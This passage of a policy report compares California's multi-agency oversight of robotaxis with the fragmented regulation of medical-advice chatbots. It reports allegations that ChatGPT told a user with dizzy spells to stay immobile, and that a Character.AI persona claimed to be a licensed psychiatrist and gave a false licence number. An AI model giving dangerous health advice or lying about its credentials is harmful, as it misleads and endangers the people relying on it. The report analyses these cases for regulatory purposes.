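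As lead agency, the DMV might treat the other bodies' concerns as secondary to its own. It also can't address a problem that it fails to notice. The CPUC should therefore keep its power to act against a carrier that misleads it, as it did against Cruise, even if the DMV is satisfied.

#### Shared incident reports

California already requires companies to send some defect and collision reports to more than one agency. A single portal could send each report, including updates and video, to every agency with authority over the car.

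The strongest objection to a shared portal is that all the agencies would read the same company account. In the Cruise case, differences in what the company told each agency helped reveal what it had left out. The portal should therefore also accept reports from police, fire crews and bus operators. An independent report from a fire crew would be more useful to the DMV than a second copy of the company's form. Britain plans a similar portal for its pilot services, where the DVSA can receive penalty notices and wider feedback.

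#### Automatic triggers

With an automatic trigger, action by one agency leads directly to action by another. California has one for the most serious cases, since a DMV suspension also suspends the company's CPUC authorisation. But no existing trigger in the state would have stopped Waymo from returning to freeways in June on its own judgement.

An open recall of driving software could trigger a DMV restriction that would last until the department had seen evidence that the remedy worked. The restriction should cover only the conditions in which the defect appears, such as freeways for the closed-lane recall and heavy rain for Waymo's flooded-road recall. An automatic suspension over the flooded-road recall would have shut down most of Waymo's service in dry weather.

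Even a narrow trigger has a drawback. A company largely controls when it decides that a defect exists, and if every recall brought a restriction, it would have more reason to put off that decision by continuing to study the problem. The DMV could reduce the incentive to delay by promising a quick decision to companies that report early and supply test results.

#### A right to a reasoned reply

British local authorities must give written reasons if they refuse consent. California could instead require the DMV to respond in writing to local evidence of a particular danger before it approves a new area, within the same six-week limit that British authorities have. To keep taxi companies from using the procedure to block competitors, the DMV would only have to answer objections about safety or emergency access at specific places.

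In San Diego, the DMV might have asked for a test at the trolley crossings or required the cars to avoid some of them at busy times. That could have kept the Waymo off the tracks in November 2026, but nobody has yet explained publicly why it stopped there.

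## Does the same problem arise with AI chatbots?

It does, for a similar reason. A robotaxi's software is both part of a vehicle and its driver, and a chatbot that answers medical questions is both a product and something like a doctor. In the United States, the federal government regulates medical products and the states license doctors, so such a chatbot may fall under both or neither. Unlike a robotaxi, it usually reaches the public without any agency's approval.

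### The advice Scott Winters received

In 2025 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. Winters later sued, and Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbot said these symptoms were not yet serious and suggested staying "recliner-bound" until there had been 8 to 10 more episodes. Winters complied and, a couple of weeks later, on 13 July, had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by blood clots. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that doctors said the lack of movement had probably made it worse.

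Winters survived and sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026 for negligence and practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The allegations are one side's account. Even if the messages are quoted accurately, a court may have to decide whether Winters would otherwise have seen a doctor in time.

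The day after Winters sued, OpenAI made ChatGPT Health, which can read a user's medical records, broadly available in the United States. *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI extended the service to more devices and added reminders about preventive care. Waymo needs the DMV's approval to enter a new county, but OpenAI apparently needed no agency's approval for either step.

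Several authorities could still take an interest in advice like this, each for a different reason.

| Authority | Question it asks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Is the software a medical device, given its intended use? | Require evidence before sale, injury reports and corrections, if the answer is yes |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Has the company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly? | Investigate, sue and seek changes |
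| Federal health-privacy office | Does a healthcare provider, an insurer or one of their contractors hold the data? | Penalise misuse of the data, but not bad advice |
| State medical boards | Is somebody practising medicine without a licence? | Ask a court to stop it |
| State attorneys general | Has the company broken state consumer law? | Sue for penalties and changes |
| Enforcers of state chatbot laws | Is the chatbot offering therapy or companionship? | Enforce bans, warnings or safety duties, depending on the state |

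### Is a chatbot a medical device?

Under federal law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. To determine that intent, the FDA can consider the product's design and how the company promotes it, as well as any disclaimer. Reading medical records and offering health suggestions is evidence of a medical purpose, though OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT does not replace doctors is evidence against one. The version Winters used was not connected to medical records, so the FDA would have had a weaker case for regulating it.

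So far the FDA has concentrated on products with a declared medical purpose. In November 2025 its outside advisers met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines these as products intended to "diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition". According to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair told members that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. The advisers therefore gave little attention to the kind of chatbot that Winters had used four months earlier.

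In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA's discussion paper proposed judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asked the FDA not to apply it to software outside the legal definition of a device.

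A chatbot that tells someone with dizzy spells to stay at home could rank as risky on both of the FDA's measures. But the measures apply only after the FDA has decided that the chatbot is a device, and that decision depends on its intended use. A company that promises less about its product may therefore face less oversight, even if people use the product in the same way.

### Is it practising medicine?

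State medical boards regulate people who practise medicine, and Pennsylvania's board has tested whether its authority extends to chatbots. In 2026 a state investigator opened a free account on Character.AI, a site where users create and talk to artificial characters. The investigator told "Emilie", a character described as a doctor of psychiatry, about feeling sad and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment and claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania. It also gave a licence number, which was false, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

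On 1 May the board asked a court to stop the site's owner, Character Technologies, from practising medicine unlawfully. Pennsylvania law did not require the board to show that anyone had been hurt, so it could act much earlier than Winters could, using evidence it had collected itself. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The suit concerns only one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) found that in June, characters on five other sites gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Cases involving a false licence are also the easiest to prove. ChatGPT's advice could have harmed Winters even if Winters was never told it was a doctor, and it is much less clear whether medical advice without such a claim counts as practising medicine. An earlier suit over a fatal overdose makes a similar argument about ChatGPT's advice on drug doses, according to Bloomberg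 Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

Licensing law has another weakness here. California's position, quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), is that "[o]nly human … medical professionals" can hold a medical licence in the state. A board can suspend a careless doctor or restrict what the doctor may do, but it cannot do this to a chatbot, because a chatbot cannot get a licence. Medical boards generally have no equivalent of the DMV's procedure for deciding whether software is a competent driver, so they must either treat a chatbot's advice as unlawful or leave it alone.

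The FDA could face the opposite problem. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, and that they expect confusion among regulators.

### State laws on therapy and companion chatbots

Some states have written new laws instead of stretching old ones. Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that states also differ over what chatbots must disclose to users.

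These laws depend on definitions too. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. That clearly covers an app sold as an AI therapist, but a company could argue that a general-purpose chatbot is only talking with a user who is depressed. A separate California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither kind of law was written for someone asking about blood pressure. Florida, where Winters lived, is not among the seven states with a ban.

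### Deception and privacy

Under consumer law, an attorney general can sue a company for misleading the public about a chatbot without settling whether the chatbot is a device or a doctor. Eight states sued OpenAI on those grounds on 14 October 2026. Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

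The FTC has similar powers nationally. By the end of September it was investigating OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and other companies, and in October it issued subpoenas over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. That inquiry is not specifically about health. In an earlier health case, the telemedicine company GoodRx agreed in 2023 to pay $1.5 million after sharing customers' health information with advertising platforms despite promising not to.

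Health privacy law also has a gap. The main federal law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them. When a patient moves a hospital record into a consumer app, the record may lose that protection. Austria reports that OpenAI's head of health said in January that HIPAA does not cover consumer products. A Senate committee approved a bill in July that would extend privacy protections to such apps, and a Washington state law already lets people sue over misuse of their health data. But stronger privacy protections would not have helped Winters, who complains of bad advice.

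### Who acted in Winters's case?

No agency appears to have acted over what happened to Winters in particular. Florida's attorney general filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and the eight states sued in October. The FDA would first have had to decide that ChatGPT was a device. A medical board could have gone to court, but only on the disputed theory that the advice counted as practicing medicine.

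Winters therefore had to sue privately, a year after the embolism, and is asking the court to pause OpenAI's health products until independent auditors have examined them. Such a pause would resemble the DMV's order taking Waymo off freeways until the company proved its cars could handle them. But the DMV has staff who work on driving systems, and it acted within a week of the incidents near Burlingame. A judge has no comparable staff, must wait for an injured person to sue, and will hear mainly from the two sides' experts. OpenAI was still expanding the service four months after Winters filed.

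The record does not show that a permit would have prevented the harm. An expert reviewer might have approved the 2025 version of ChatGPT, since most of its answers about health were probably sensible. Reviewing every such chatbot would also delay help for people who cannot easily see a doctor, leaving some of them worse off. One can compare robotaxis' crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but nobody publishes an equivalent count of harmful answers per million medical questions, or knows what the people asking them would have done without a chatbot.

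### How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act assigns AI models and the products built on them to different supervisors. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, on which companies build chatbots and other products. National market-surveillance authorities supervise most of those products, while the authorities that already oversee medical devices continue to do so.

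The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The AI Office could already monitor products built on a model from the same company. The amendment made the office the sole supervisor of these products under the act, with some exceptions, including medical devices.

| Product | Supervisor under the amended AI Act |
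|---|---|
| The model behind ChatGPT | AI Office |
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office |
| A wellbeing app that another company builds on OpenAI's model | National market-surveillance authority |
| A chatbot whose maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease | National authorities for medical devices |

An official investigating ChatGPT's answers can also examine the model without waiting for a second agency to share information. But different agencies may supervise two apps that give identical advice because different companies made them. Whether the stricter rules for medical devices apply still depends on an app's intended purpose.

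A clear supervisor also matters less if there is no clear rule. The act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bans certain harmful forms of manipulation, but it sets no accuracy standard for medical advice from general-purpose chatbots. Makers of the most powerful models must assess systemic risks, which can include risks to public health, but one person's missed diagnosis hardly counts as a systemic risk. The Omnibus postponed the act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices until August 2028, and existing device law applies in the meantime.

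The EU has no direct equivalent of the HIPAA gap, because its data protection law covers health data whoever holds it.

### A frontier-AI regulator in Washington?

Members of Congress have proposed a regulator for the most advanced models, usually called frontier AI. Three proposals were pending in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

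Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to California's system for robotaxis because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

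None of the three would override stronger state laws, so states could keep their therapy bans and their own lawsuits. Questions about devices, deception and medical practice would presumably stay with the FDA, the FTC and the medical boards. That makes sense if the new regulator mainly looks for catastrophic dangers. But a model could pass a test for whether it helps people make biological weapons and still give poor advice about dizzy spells. Congress would add another body without deciding who is responsible for ordinary medical advice, unless it also required the agencies to consult each other or share reports.

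### What carries over from robotaxis

Regulators of chatbots also depend heavily on evidence that the company controls. Winters has a record of the conversations, and Pennsylvania's investigator needed only a free account, so outsiders can examine a chatbot's individual answers more easily than a robotaxi's driving. But only the company can see how often millions of other users get similar answers. Medical device makers must report serious injuries to the FDA, but OpenAI has no such duty for a product that does not count as a device. No federal rule gives the public anything like NHTSA's crash reports for chatbots.

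Even the user may not know what an answer from ChatGPT Health was based on, because it does not show which medical records it used. Advice based on one lab result can look as complete as advice based on a full history. Austria, a former nurse who teaches health data privacy, proposes that each answer list which record systems and dates were searched and which categories of records the patient withheld. This would cost little and give regulators something to check, though it would not show whether the advice was right.

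Jurisdiction over chatbots depends on definitions, as it did for Tesla with the definition of Level 2. The terms "device", "therapy" and "practice of medicine" each bring a chatbot under one authority and exclude others. The company can partly control which term applies, since it writes the product's description and disclaimers.

Harm to people who don't use the chatbot is also hard to assign to a regulator. If a chatbot coaches a user to attack someone, as Iowa alleges ChatGPT has done, the victim never agreed to OpenAI's terms and has no conversation to show a regulator. The rules on devices and doctors mainly protect patients, much as the CPUC's Passenger Safety Plan protects riders. The comparison is limited, because the person most at risk from bad medical advice is usually the one who asked for it.

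### Where the comparison breaks down

California's strongest tools depend on the permit that a robotaxi company needs to operate. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no permit that an agency could restrict. Officials can instead seek a court order or a settlement, but both take longer and may require proving that the company broke the law.

A robotaxi also has a definite location, so police can see it stopped across a trolley line and the DMV can approve service one county at a time. A chatbot gives advice in private and in every state at once. A state can still make rules for its residents, but a company may find it simpler to change the product nationwide, which effectively lets the strictest state decide for the others. The company may instead block a feature in one state, though users may get around the block. Either way, the case for national rules is stronger for chatbots than for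 robotaxis, which encounter different streets and fire crews in each city.

The hardest difference to regulate is that a chatbot's use can change while the product stays the same. A robotaxi carries passengers within an operational design domain that the state has approved. ChatGPT can help with a recipe in one message and chest pain in the next, without OpenAI applying to any agency for approval. OpenAI can say what ChatGPT is not for, but that does not stop people from asking it for help with those things.

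An approval based on intended use would therefore miss much of what people do with a chatbot, and one covering every possible use would be nearly impossible to write. Regulators could instead set duties that apply once a particular kind of conversation begins. For example, they could require a chatbot that starts assessing symptoms to recognise signs of an emergency and tell the user to seek care, whatever its maker calls it. An agency could test that from an ordinary account, as Pennsylvania's investigator did, and would not first have to decide whether to treat the chatbot as a device or a doctor.
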